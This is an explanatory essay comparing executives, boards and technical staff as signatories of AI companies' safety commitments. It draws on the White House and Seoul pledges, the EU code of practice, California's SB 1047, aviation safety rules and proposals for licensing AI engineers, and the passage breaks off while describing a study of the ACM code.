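# Who should sign a company's AI safety commitments: executives and board members, or technical staff

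## What safety commitments are and whose names are on them

An AI safety commitment is a public promise by an AI company, or by people who work in one, about limiting the dangers of its systems. Companies have promised governments that they will test their models before release and guard them against theft, and several have published policies on when they would hold a model back. Each promise has somebody's name on it, and people who want these promises kept disagree about who should sign. Some want the executives and board members who can commit the company. Others want the engineers and researchers who do the work, and a third group wants both to sign, each for something different.

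People disagree about who should sign because keeping a safety commitment depends on both technical staff and executives. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its severe risks below limits chosen in advance (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, archived by AGORA, 2024). For a company to keep that promise, a researcher has to test the model and find that it is over the limit. The chief executive then has to accept the finding and stop the project, even if the company loses revenue or falls behind rivals. The researcher usually cannot stop the project and the chief executive usually cannot check the test, so neither can guarantee the commitment alone.

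### Who does what inside an AI company

The board is the group of directors who oversee the company and who appoint and can remove its chief executive. Companies differ in what their directors must consider. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, needed permission from the attorneys general of California and Delaware to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The two officials obtained 20 concessions in return. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the restructuring, says the most important one requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also has a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect directors.

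Executives, meaning the chief executive and other senior managers, run the company day to day. They set budgets and release dates, and they have authority to bind, the legal power to commit the company by signing. The general counsel (the company's chief lawyer) and the head of public policy are also executives, and their names appear on safety commitments more often than a newcomer might expect.

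Technical staff are the engineers and researchers without executive rank who build, test and secure AI systems. They find out whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen or break into a hardened network. They usually cannot commit their employer to anything.

Heads of research and heads of safety fall somewhere between executives and technical staff. They understand the tests, or did the work themselves until recently, but they also manage people and report to top executives. In August 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web that the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to one head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson was disputing a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for catastrophic risks,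 so who holds these jobs can be contentious.

### Safety frameworks, and who decides under them

The most detailed promises are in safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on which AI capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. A framework usually lists the capabilities, a threshold for each, tests for whether a model has crossed it, and safeguards that the company must then have in place. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

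A safety framework can include recommendations and goals as well as commitments. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company declines to commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". Anyone asked to sign such a document would want to know which parts the signature covers.

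Frameworks also assign responsibilities. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document from a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has a section on risk responsibility, with headings for defining responsibilities and allocating resources. The two leading American start-ups handle risk responsibility differently.

Under OpenAI's 2025 version, a Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends whether to deploy it. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. That same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and can decide without the group, which OpenAI states has no power to "filibuster". A board committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI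 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI has since begun to rewrite these rules after concluding that its coming Astra model may have reached the critical threshold for hacking.

At Anthropic, subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which colleagues then criticise. The report and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. These two approve the report and decide what happens to the models, then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the trust. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much the same danger anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves. Anthropic also commits to showing the full text to at least 200 employees.

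At both companies, technical staff write the assessment and executives decide on it. The relevant difference for signatures is that Anthropic requires a second officer's approval, whereas OpenAI's experts only advise.

OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, with which it intends to satisfy California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Under the framework, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, overseen by its own directors, is responsible for compliance in Europe. The section on responsibility names no individuals.

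### Three kinds of document

People use "sign" for three different acts, and much of the argument over who should sign depends on which one they mean.

A company commitment is a promise in the company's name, whoever signs for it. The first major set of AI safety promises to a government was of this kind. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises at the White House, and AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) is a copy of the official fact sheet. The companies would:

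- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts;
- share information about managing risks with one another, governments and academics;
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief could copy;
- help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways, such as watermarks, to show that content is AI-generated;
- report publicly what their systems can and cannot do;
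- give priority to research on societal risks;
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Nearly all of this is work for technical staff, but the fact sheet names no one from the companies. Yao (2023), in *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices*, used a photograph to identify the people who met President Biden that day as the chief executives of Anthropic, Inflection and Amazon's cloud business, the presidents of OpenAI and Microsoft, and the global affairs presidents of Google and Meta. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen companies. The promises carried no penalty, and nobody created a mechanism to monitor them, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

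The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 follow the same pattern but demand more. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the original seven companies agreed to them, along with Cohere, IBM, Mistral AI, xAI, Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, and other organisations had joined by February 2025. Under the first five of the eight numbered commitments, a company assesses the risks of its models, sets thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explains how it will stay below them, decides in advance what it will do if it cannot, and keeps investing in its ability to do all this. The last two concern openness towards the public and governments.

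The sixth commitment bears directly on who should sign. Under it, companies are to keep the first five by, among other things, "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so". Each company chooses which roles to assign and at what rank. AGORA's copy of the commitments lists organisations at the top and no individuals.

The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, includes remarks from people at thirteen of the sixteen companies. Lawyers and policy chiefs spoke for Google DeepMind, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Chief executives spoke for Cohere, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute. The only two speakers with clearly technical roles were G42's chief technology officer and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI who also ran a research non-profit. Companies choose spokespeople for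 many reasons, so the press release is limited evidence, but it gives a fair picture of who handles such promises.

A company's commitments stay with the company when the person who spoke for it leaves. Mustafa Suleyman represented Inflection at the White House, but he had left for Microsoft by the time of the Seoul summit, where co-founder Reid Hoffman spoke for Inflection. The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires the signature to come from someone with authority to bind the company, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

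A personal statement is a letter or pledge that people sign in their own names, without binding their employer. The best known is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that Hendrycks directs, released on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Ilya Sutskever (then OpenAI's chief scientist), company researchers, university professors and a member of Congress. Meta's leaders did not sign, and the organisers confirmed signatories' identities by email or personal contact, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

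Sam Altman's signature on that sentence did not commit OpenAI to anything. A chief executive who signs a personal statement lends it their reputation and perhaps some publicity, but the company remains free to do as it likes. The sentence is also an opinion about priorities and contains no promise. A personal signature stays with the signer when they change employers. Sutskever signed in 2023 while at OpenAI, and in July 2026 he signed another letter while at a different company, Safe Superintelligence.

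People inside the AI industry have signed several open letters. Thirteen people signed the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024, about retaliation against those who speak up (The Verge, *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*). In 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", about military uses of AI (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). The later letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked for government help in building the means to slow AI development, and had 1,324 signatories when Willison (2026) described it in *Open letters about AI development*.

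A certification is a signed declaration that stated facts are true or that somebody has followed the rules, often with a legal penalty if it is false. For example, the chief executive and finance chief of a company listed in the United States sign to vouch for its accounts. They cannot check every figure, so many rely on sub-certifications, which are declarations by lower-level managers or employees. A certification does not have to include a promise about the future. Its value depends on whether the signatory knew or checked that the facts were true.

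None of the best-known AI documents is a certification. Anthropic's process for approving a Risk Report comes fairly close, since two people take responsibility for whether an assessment is adequate, but the approval is an internal decision under a voluntary policy and nobody makes a sworn statement.

| Document | Date | Whose names are on it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | Company commitment |
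| Statement on extinction risk | May 2023 | Chief executives, company researchers, professors, public figures | Personal statement |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies, later more | Company commitment |
| "Right to Warn" | June 2024 | 13 individuals | Personal statement |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | 26 companies at first | Company commitment |
| "We Will Not Be Divided" | 2026 | Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees | Personal statement |
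| "Pacing the Frontier" | July 2026 | 1,324 employees of AI companies, some of them executives | Personal statement |

Kroet (2025) gives the figure for the EU code. Meta had announced beforehand that it would not sign. The signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) shows that xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### Where the views divide

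The table lists commitments made by companies and statements made by individuals. None of the commitments has an engineer's name on it. Whether that is a fault depends on four questions.

Who signs matters partly because someone must be able to make the company keep its word when doing so is expensive. OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the experts, and its board can overrule the chief executive. This favours signatures from executives and board members, unless they are the ones who want to break the promise. The signer's knowledge also matters. An executive who signs that a model is below a threshold is relying on tests that other people designed and ran, and those people may have doubts that never reached the final draft.

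Credibility depends on how outsiders see the signature. They may discount a chief executive's promise as publicity, and they may doubt a researcher's promise if the researcher cannot deliver it. The last question is accountability, or who answers for a broken promise. This was already an open question on the day of the White House announcement, when O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, noted the lack of any detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

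## The case for executives and board members

The case for having executives and board members sign is partly legal, because a company can make a promise only through a person with authority to act for it. It is also managerial, because the same people control what the company needs to keep the promise.

### Authority to bind

Lawyers distinguish actual authority from apparent authority. Actual authority is power the company has given someone, either explicitly or as a normal part of a job. Apparent authority exists when the company has led an outsider to reasonably believe that someone has such power, whether or not the company gave it.

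Suppose an AI company's board gives its head of policy actual authority to sign an agreement allowing government testers ten days with each new model before release. If the head of policy signs for thirty days, and the officials don't know about the limit, the company may have to provide thirty anyway, because it sent this person to negotiate and the officials had good reason to trust the title. If a researcher at the company had signed the same agreement, the company would probably owe nothing. Research jobs do not normally include making agreements with governments, so an official who relied on the researcher's signature without asking further would have trouble showing that this was reasonable.

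A signatory needs authority to commit a company, but the document must also be legally binding. The White House and Seoul promises were voluntary, and even a senior executive's signature would not have made them contracts. But a company cannot easily dismiss a promise as one employee's private opinion when an officer with authority made it in the company's name.

The European Union has adopted this view for its Code of Practice. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission asks for a signatory with "sufficient authority to bind the provider" and gives a senior executive as an example. The invitation does not explain the rule, but the terms offered to signatories suggest that the Commission needs to know the company itself has accepted them. For companies that sign, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the code,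 which spares them paperwork and makes the Commission's behaviour easier to predict. Companies that don't sign have to show that they comply with the AI Act in another way, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's, and the Commission warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models. The signature form covers only who accepts the code for the company, while the code's safety chapter divides the duties among several levels of the company.

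### Control over the work

Suppose a company promises to test every new model for a month before release. Researchers will run the tests, but executives will decide how many researchers to hire, how much computing power to provide, and whether to delay the launch if the tests overrun. A year later, executives will also decide whether to promote the researcher who held up the launch. A researcher who signed the promise would therefore have to ask executives for nearly everything needed to keep it. The Seoul commitments promise "sufficient resources", and it is hard to see how anyone without a budget could make that promise.

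Aviation regulators already require executives to sign safety commitments. Under Part 5 of the US Federal Aviation Administration's regulations, airlines, charter operators and some aircraft manufacturers must run a safety management system, an organised way of finding and controlling hazards. The system starts from a written safety policy, which an "accountable executive" must sign. This person must have final authority over the operations, control the money and staff they need, and be ultimately responsible for their safety. The definition does not mention engineering knowledge. The signatory needs control of resources because the policy must include a statement about providing them, and someone without that control cannot honestly make one. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for civil aviation, has the same signature requirement in its international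 standard on safety management.

The American regulation requires the accountable executive, after signing the policy, to communicate it throughout the organisation, review it regularly, and order action when safety performance falls short.

British guidance makes a similar recommendation for different reasons. Employers with five or more employees must have a written health and safety policy, and the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace-safety regulator, advises the employer or the most senior person in the company to sign the statement of intent that opens it. The reasoning is in guidance for directors that the regulator published with the Institute of Directors, which lists "strong and active leadership from the top" as its first principle. On this account, the signature is partly for employees. If they see that the head of the company has signed a safety policy, they have some reason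 to think that following it will not harm their careers.

Both rules come from settings where an outside authority can enforce what is signed. An airline needs a certificate to fly, and the regulator can revoke it. British inspectors can stop dangerous work and prosecute. AI companies mostly sign safety commitments without comparable enforcement, so these rules are better evidence of whom regulators want to deal with than of what a signature would achieve by itself.

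### A leader who cannot plead ignorance

Leaders of a large company can easily miss problems, because bad news passes through several managers on its way up and each has a reason to soften it. A chief executive who has signed a statement that the safety tests took place cannot later claim that nobody mentioned the tests without admitting to having signed the statement unchecked. The risk of having to admit this gives the executive a reason to ask questions before signing.

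California nearly enacted a law requiring senior executives to sign AI safety certifications. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, was a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The version Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024 applied the requirement to developers that could not rule out hazardous capabilities in such a model. Each had to send a yearly certification of compliance, signed by "the chief technology officer, or a more senior corporate officer", to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. The certification had to cover the model's possible dangerous capabilities, test results, and the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent harm.

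The signatory's required rank stayed the same as the bill went through the legislature, while the penalty for a false certification and how much the signatory had to disclose both changed.

The original signature clause did not mention perjury. That penalty applied to a separate document, in which a developer certified its determination, made before training, that it could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the 20 March version, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), also mentions perjury only in connection with that determination. CalChamber (2024), the business lobby, complained in early April of "excessively harsh penalties, including potentially criminal liability", and gave the same determination as its example.

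By 16 April, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) also required the officer to make the yearly certification of compliance "under penalty of perjury", so an officer who knowingly lied could have faced prosecution. The same words were still in the 5 June version.

Later that month came a change that matters more for the question of who should sign. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) set out amendments under which the signing officer had to describe how they had verified compliance. The description had to include:

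- the materials that the officer had reviewed;
- the testing or other evaluation that supported the certification;
- contact details for any third parties on whom the officer had relied.

The amendments kept the perjury provision and, from 2028, would have required a certificate from an accredited outside auditor in addition to the officer's own. They also removed the exemption for models that developers had judged safe, so every developer of a covered model would need an officer to sign.

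The August 15 amendments to SB 1047 removed perjury from the bill's certification requirement. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, describes the change as part of a response to industry, academics and open-source developers. The certification became a "statement of compliance" and would go to the state's Attorney General, because the amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division. The overview adds that existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would still apply.

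The bill the California Legislature passed at the end of August kept both the officer's signature and the description of the officer's checks. A developer would have had to file its first statement within 30 days of putting a model into use and another every year after that. Starting in 2026, the lead auditor would have signed a separate yearly audit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

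The bill's formal findings do not explain why an officer of that rank should sign. The Assembly committee's reason for the bill as a whole came from technical staff. Its analysis opens with the "Right to Warn" letter, in which current and former employees wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that special corporate governance structures would not change this. The committee presented SB 1047 as a way to strengthen companies' weak obligations to share what they know about risks. Distrust of company leaders was thus a reason to require one of them to sign, provided that the state could check the statement and employees could report a false one without losing their jobs.

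Setting the minimum rank at chief technology officer was a compromise, because that officer is usually closer to the work than a chief executive and still senior enough to speak for the company. But a company could have chosen a more senior officer who understood less. California's later privacy rules add a knowledge requirement for the executive who certifies a cybersecurity audit. SB 1047 had no such requirement and relied on the description of checks to expose a signatory who had not made any.

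### The chief executive's signature and the board's

Chief executives and board members are quite different signatories. A chief executive can sign quickly and usually makes the decision the promise covers, as at OpenAI. But the chief executive is also the person most tempted to break the promise when a rival releases something better, and no subordinate is well placed to object.

Directors are better placed to sign than the chief executive, because they can overrule or replace him or her. They act by resolution, a formal decision that the company records, and a resolution stays in force until the board changes it, even if the chief executive leaves. If only the chief executive has signed, the company may still be committed on paper, but a successor may care much less about a predecessor's promise.

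A chief executive's signature is also poor evidence that the board agrees. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita surveyed companies whose chief executives had signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement on corporate purpose. Almost all of those that replied had not asked their boards to approve it.

Saviano (2024), in *Politicians and nonprofits will struggle to keep AI in check*, argued that boards should do much more than approve what managers bring them. Saviano thinks governments and non-profits are unlikely to restrain AI companies effectively, so directors must set the limits of what is morally acceptable in everything their company does with AI. The article does not discuss signatures, and Saviano works for EY, a firm that advises boards, but the argument is relevant to who should sign. It rests partly on the 1996 *Caremark* decision, in which a Delaware court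 required directors, at a minimum, to have a system of oversight, monitor it and act on red flags. Saviano considers this standard too low for AI. Under it, a board that had adopted a safety commitment by its own resolution would at least find it harder to deny that a breach was a red flag.

A board's power over its chief executive is sometimes weaker than it looks. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so directors who tried to replace him could lose their own seats. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Directors also meet only occasionally, and much of what they know about a model comes from the executives they are supposed to supervise. A board can also repeal its own resolution by the same vote that passed it.

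These weaknesses are not a reason to have the chief executive sign alone, since a chief executive who can defy the board can also defy a promise the board never adopted. On this view, it is better for the chief executive to sign the commitment and the board to adopt it by resolution. The chief executive is then responsible for carrying it out, and any attempt to drop it has to go before board members who did not make that decision under pressure from a launch date.

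### Signing without understanding, and changing course later

Critics of this view object that executives and board members sign commitments they do not understand and can later reverse them.

The first complaint is plausible for many boards. Saviano reported that only 13% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had any kind of board-level technology committee, and urged boards to give a vacant seat to a technologist. AI companies presumably do better than the average large company, and some of their chief executives are researchers by training. But even those chief executives have not run the current tests on their companies' latest models themselves.

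The usual reply is that the law can require a signatory to consult people who do understand. SB 1047 would have worked this way by requiring an officer to describe their checks in a document for the Attorney General, where an officer with nothing to list would have had to leave the space blank. Aviation rules require the accountable executive to appoint managers who watch for hazards and report back regularly, and British employers must by law consult their employees about health and safety. None of this guarantees understanding, since an officer can list fifty documents after reading only their summaries. But it does leave a record, and if one of those documents contained a warning, investigators would know that the officer had it.

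The second complaint is harder to answer, because the power to commit a company generally includes the power to reverse that commitment. According to the European Commission, for example, a signatory to the EU code may withdraw at any time, and companies are invited to sign the new version when the code changes. Choosing a more junior signatory would not help, because a researcher who lacks the authority to withdraw the company's promise also lacks the authority to make it.

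A rule can force a company to disclose changes to its safety commitments. The first version of SB 1047 gave developers ten business days to send a modified safety protocol to the state office. The version that the California Legislature passed gave them 30 days after a material change, but it also required them to publish the new text, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and public safety, and to show the Attorney General the unredacted text on request. Rivals, journalists and the company's own staff could then have compared the old and new versions. But a company could still have weakened its protocol, released a model under the weaker terms and published the change four weeks later. Requiring notice before a change took effect would have given them time to object.

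A law can also discourage companies from withdrawing. A company that leaves the EU code loses the lighter treatment that came with signing, but the AI Act still applies to it. No such law backed the White House promises, so the executives who made them could abandon them with little consequence beyond embarrassment.

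## The case for engineers and researchers

The executives who make a company's safety promise can usually withdraw it. Supporters of technical signatures prefer a promise from engineers and researchers, because a company cannot train, test or release a model without them. Some supporters also want these staff to make the promise to their profession, as doctors do, so that no employer can cancel it.

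### What technical staff control

Even a precise company commitment leaves technical staff with many decisions. If a company has promised to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the testers choose the questions, the number of attempts and how hard to push when the model refuses. Even if they did all of this quickly and badly, the company could truthfully say it had tested the model. The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma (2023) made a similar point about regulation in *Setting a Higher Bar*. Regulators can require red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, but they cannot specify in advance what separates good red-teaming from perfunctory red-teaming, because the answer changes as the field learns more.

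Some of these choices are ethical as well as technical. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) describes COMPAS, an algorithm for bail and sentencing decisions. Its high scores predicted reoffending consistently across races, but among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were more than twice as likely to have received a higher score. Researchers showed that no design could be fair in both respects. If a chief executive had promised a fair system, the engineers would still have had to choose between the two.

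Technical staff also tend to notice problems first. Managers can overrule them, as they did before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, but replacing them is harder. Sharma notes that AI engineers are in high demand and can bargain with their employers. A company can manage without one dissenting researcher, but losing most of the team that understands a half-finished model would be very expensive, particularly if the team joined a rival. Staff have already used this power by protesting and resigning.

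A refusal by one person may achieve little, though. If a careful engineer resigns, the company can give the work to a less careful one, and the engineer who resigned loses a salary without making the model any safer. Supporters of licensing want to solve this by putting every qualified engineer under the same rules.

### A licensed profession

Sharma proposes that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products. The US government would create a licensing board to set education and experience requirements for applicants and write technical and ethical standards for licence-holders. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who, for example, had failed to check training data for privacy violations. A professional tribunal would then investigate and could fine the engineer or suspend or revoke the licence.

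People harmed by an AI system could also sue the engineer for malpractice. The jury would then have to compare the engineer's work with what competent members of the profession normally do, as described by expert witnesses, whereas in an ordinary negligence case it may ignore industry custom and decide for itself what was reasonable. An engineer who had skipped a standard test would have little defence, but one who had followed the standards would have a good defence even if the system caused harm, which matters because some AI failures are unpredictable.

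Sharma's proposal bears on who should sign mainly because it would give engineers what Sharma calls a "shield" against management. When a manager tells an engineer to skip a safety check to meet a launch date, the engineer can object, but the manager can give the job to someone else. If a licensing standard required the check, the engineer could answer that skipping it would be malpractice. Any licensed replacement would have the same reason to refuse, and a company that forced either of them to skip it would expose itself to liability. Sharma also expects employers to pay for engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, which would give companies a financial reason not to issue such orders.

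The standards could cover large decisions as well as individual checks. Sharma gives the example of open-sourcing a highly capable model, which lets outsiders run and modify it. If the profession prohibited this, Meta could not make its engineers do it.

A professional duty would also follow engineers between employers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not bind a researcher who leaves for a rival, but a licensing standard would apply at both companies, and neither could repeal it. Sharma thinks a licence would also make leaving easier, since engineers starting their own companies could show it to investors.

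Sharma anticipates the objection that boards, executives and product teams decide what a company builds, and replies that these people lack the expertise to judge whether their plans are feasible or wise. Sharma compares them to a hospital's board, which sets the budget but cannot cut it so deeply that doctors would have to commit malpractice. The comparison works for an established profession like medicine, because doctors can resist with the support of licensing laws, medical standards and courts. AI engineers do not yet have equivalent protection, so the comparison supports making AI engineering a profession more than asking engineers to sign today.

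It is also unclear who would need a licence. Sharma would exempt people in research labs and open-source communities, on the grounds that they are not building systems for the public, and would let the licensing board decide whether testing a model counts as engineering. Safety frameworks depend heavily on research and testing. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, for instance, applies while a model is in development. If the board defined the profession narrowly, it could license the people who turn a model into a product but not those who measure its dangers.

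### The engineer's seal

In engineering, a technical expert's signature already has legal force. A licensed engineer in the United States seals the final drawings for a bridge or large building and thereby takes responsibility for the design. Builders generally cannot get a permit without the seal, so the engineer can stop a project by withholding it.

Sharma uses the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, where a walkway collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people, to illustrate what the seal means. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that a colleague would catch any mistake. When the case came before the American Society of Civil Engineers, the defence was that each engineer was responsible only for their own part of the work. The society's conduct committee found instead that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for every element of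 the structure. Missouri also revoked the licences of two engineers.

Large AI projects have the same problem of divided responsibility, and Sharma would deal with it the same way. Whoever gave final approval to the engineering of an AI product would answer for all of it, from data selection to red-teaming. At a company such as OpenAI, however, the chief executive has the last word on deployment. To introduce a seal, the company would have to give a licensed engineer the power to block a release, which is more authority than most executives have.

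The comparison with buildings has other weaknesses. A structural engineer can calculate the load on a beam and compare it with a published building code. Nobody has an equally settled way to calculate whether a model will help a novice make a pathogen, so an AI engineer's seal would certify compliance with much vaguer standards. Many American states also exempt manufacturers' in-house engineers from licensing, and AI researchers are in much the same position, since they too work for the company that makes the product. The seal is therefore a good precedent for giving a technical person a veto, but a weaker one when that person is an employee of the company.

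### Oaths without a licence

A voluntary oath would be much easier to introduce. The surgeon Dana Suskind proposed one in a *Time* article, *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* (2025). The "Hinton Oath" is named after Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer who has warned that people could lose control of the technology. Engineers would promise, among other things, not to create tools that nobody can oversee, control or reverse, and to ask before deployment who benefits and who bears the risks. Suskind offers the text as a starting point for people who know the field better. The oath comes with no licence, regulator or penalty, so an engineer who broke it might lose the respect of colleagues but little else.

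Another doctor, Nikolaos Siafakas, had proposed an earlier oath in his 2021 paper *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?* He hoped it would protect scientists from malicious employers, and suggested that people who broke it might lose the right to work in AI. Somebody would need the power to impose that penalty. Siafakas accepts that personal responsibility is not enough, and calls for institutions to define malpractice in AI and for regulators who can influence research funding. He also acknowledges that the original Hippocratic Oath did not prevent Nazi medical atrocities or the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left black men with syphilis untreated.

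*Oaths and the ethics of automated data* (Mannell, Fordyce and Jethani, 2023) makes the main case against such oaths. The paper is about data scientists, but most of its argument applies to AI engineers too. It objects that an oath is an individual answer to a systemic problem. Companies profit from collecting and using data, yet an oath would mostly penalise their workers and draw responsibility away from those who profit. Data scientists also lack the clear professional identity that doctors have, so it is unclear who would punish a breach. And a promise to do no harm means little when people disagree about what counts as harm. The paper does allow that proposals for oaths can encourage cultural change in the technology industry.

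Sharma largely agrees with this diagnosis and blames competition between companies for much careless engineering. The licensing proposal would address the lack of anyone to punish a breach by creating a tribunal that could revoke engineers' licences. It would also replace "do no harm" with detailed standards and put some pressure on companies through liability and insurance. But it only partly answers the complaint about penalising workers. The tribunal could end a researcher's career over a skipped test, but it would have no jurisdiction over the unlicensed chief executive who set the impossible deadline. The company might be sued, but only after the harm had occurred.

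The existing professions also give reasons for caution, and Sharma discusses several of them. American medical boards are short of money and staff, and often tolerate poor care. Sharma proposes funding the AI board properly, appointing members of the public to it, and perhaps having a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the standards. These changes would make the profession depend quite heavily on the government, but Sharma wants a profession partly because the government is slow and lacks expertise.

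Licensing can also protect licence holders from competition. Cosmetologists in the United States need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Sharma replies that even severe critics of licensing accept it where customers cannot judge the quality of a service, and proposes a board with as many non-practising engineers as practising ones.

The time needed to write standards may be the harder problem. Sharma wants them to be as thorough as the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, which took thousands of experts six years to revise. ChatGPT is only four years old. Sharma argues that a profession can begin with crude minimum rules against the worst practices and improve them later. That seems right, but crude rules would give an engineer less to cite when refusing an order.

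### The Right to Warn letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter published in June 2024, asked for a different kind of protection. Eleven of its thirteen signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked there. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of an AI company to give his name. Hinton and two other prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

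The signatories argued that, without effective government oversight, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies accountable to the public. But confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking, and ordinary whistleblower protections covered mainly illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

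- A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, or retaliate against critics by interfering with financial benefits they have already earned.
- It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It will support a culture of open criticism and let these people raise concerns publicly as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
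- It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In return, the signatories accept that once a company has an adequate anonymous process, employees should try it before going public.

All four are promises that companies would make to their staff. The signatories did not offer to guarantee the safety of any model, and they could not have granted themselves the protections they wanted, because only someone with authority to bind the company could do that. The letter supports part of the case for technical staff, since it comes from people who knew about risks and wanted to act on them. But it also shows how exposed they felt. Current employees know the most about the latest models, yet four of the five would not put their names to a letter about being allowed to speak. They would probably have been at least as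 reluctant to sign a public statement that a particular model was safe or unsafe.

### Whether signing changes the signer

Supporters of oaths also hope that making a promise will change how a person behaves. Experiments offer some support for this, but their conditions were quite unlike those inside an AI company.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, studied the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code. Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, many adapted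 from questions programmers had posted online, and for each, chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

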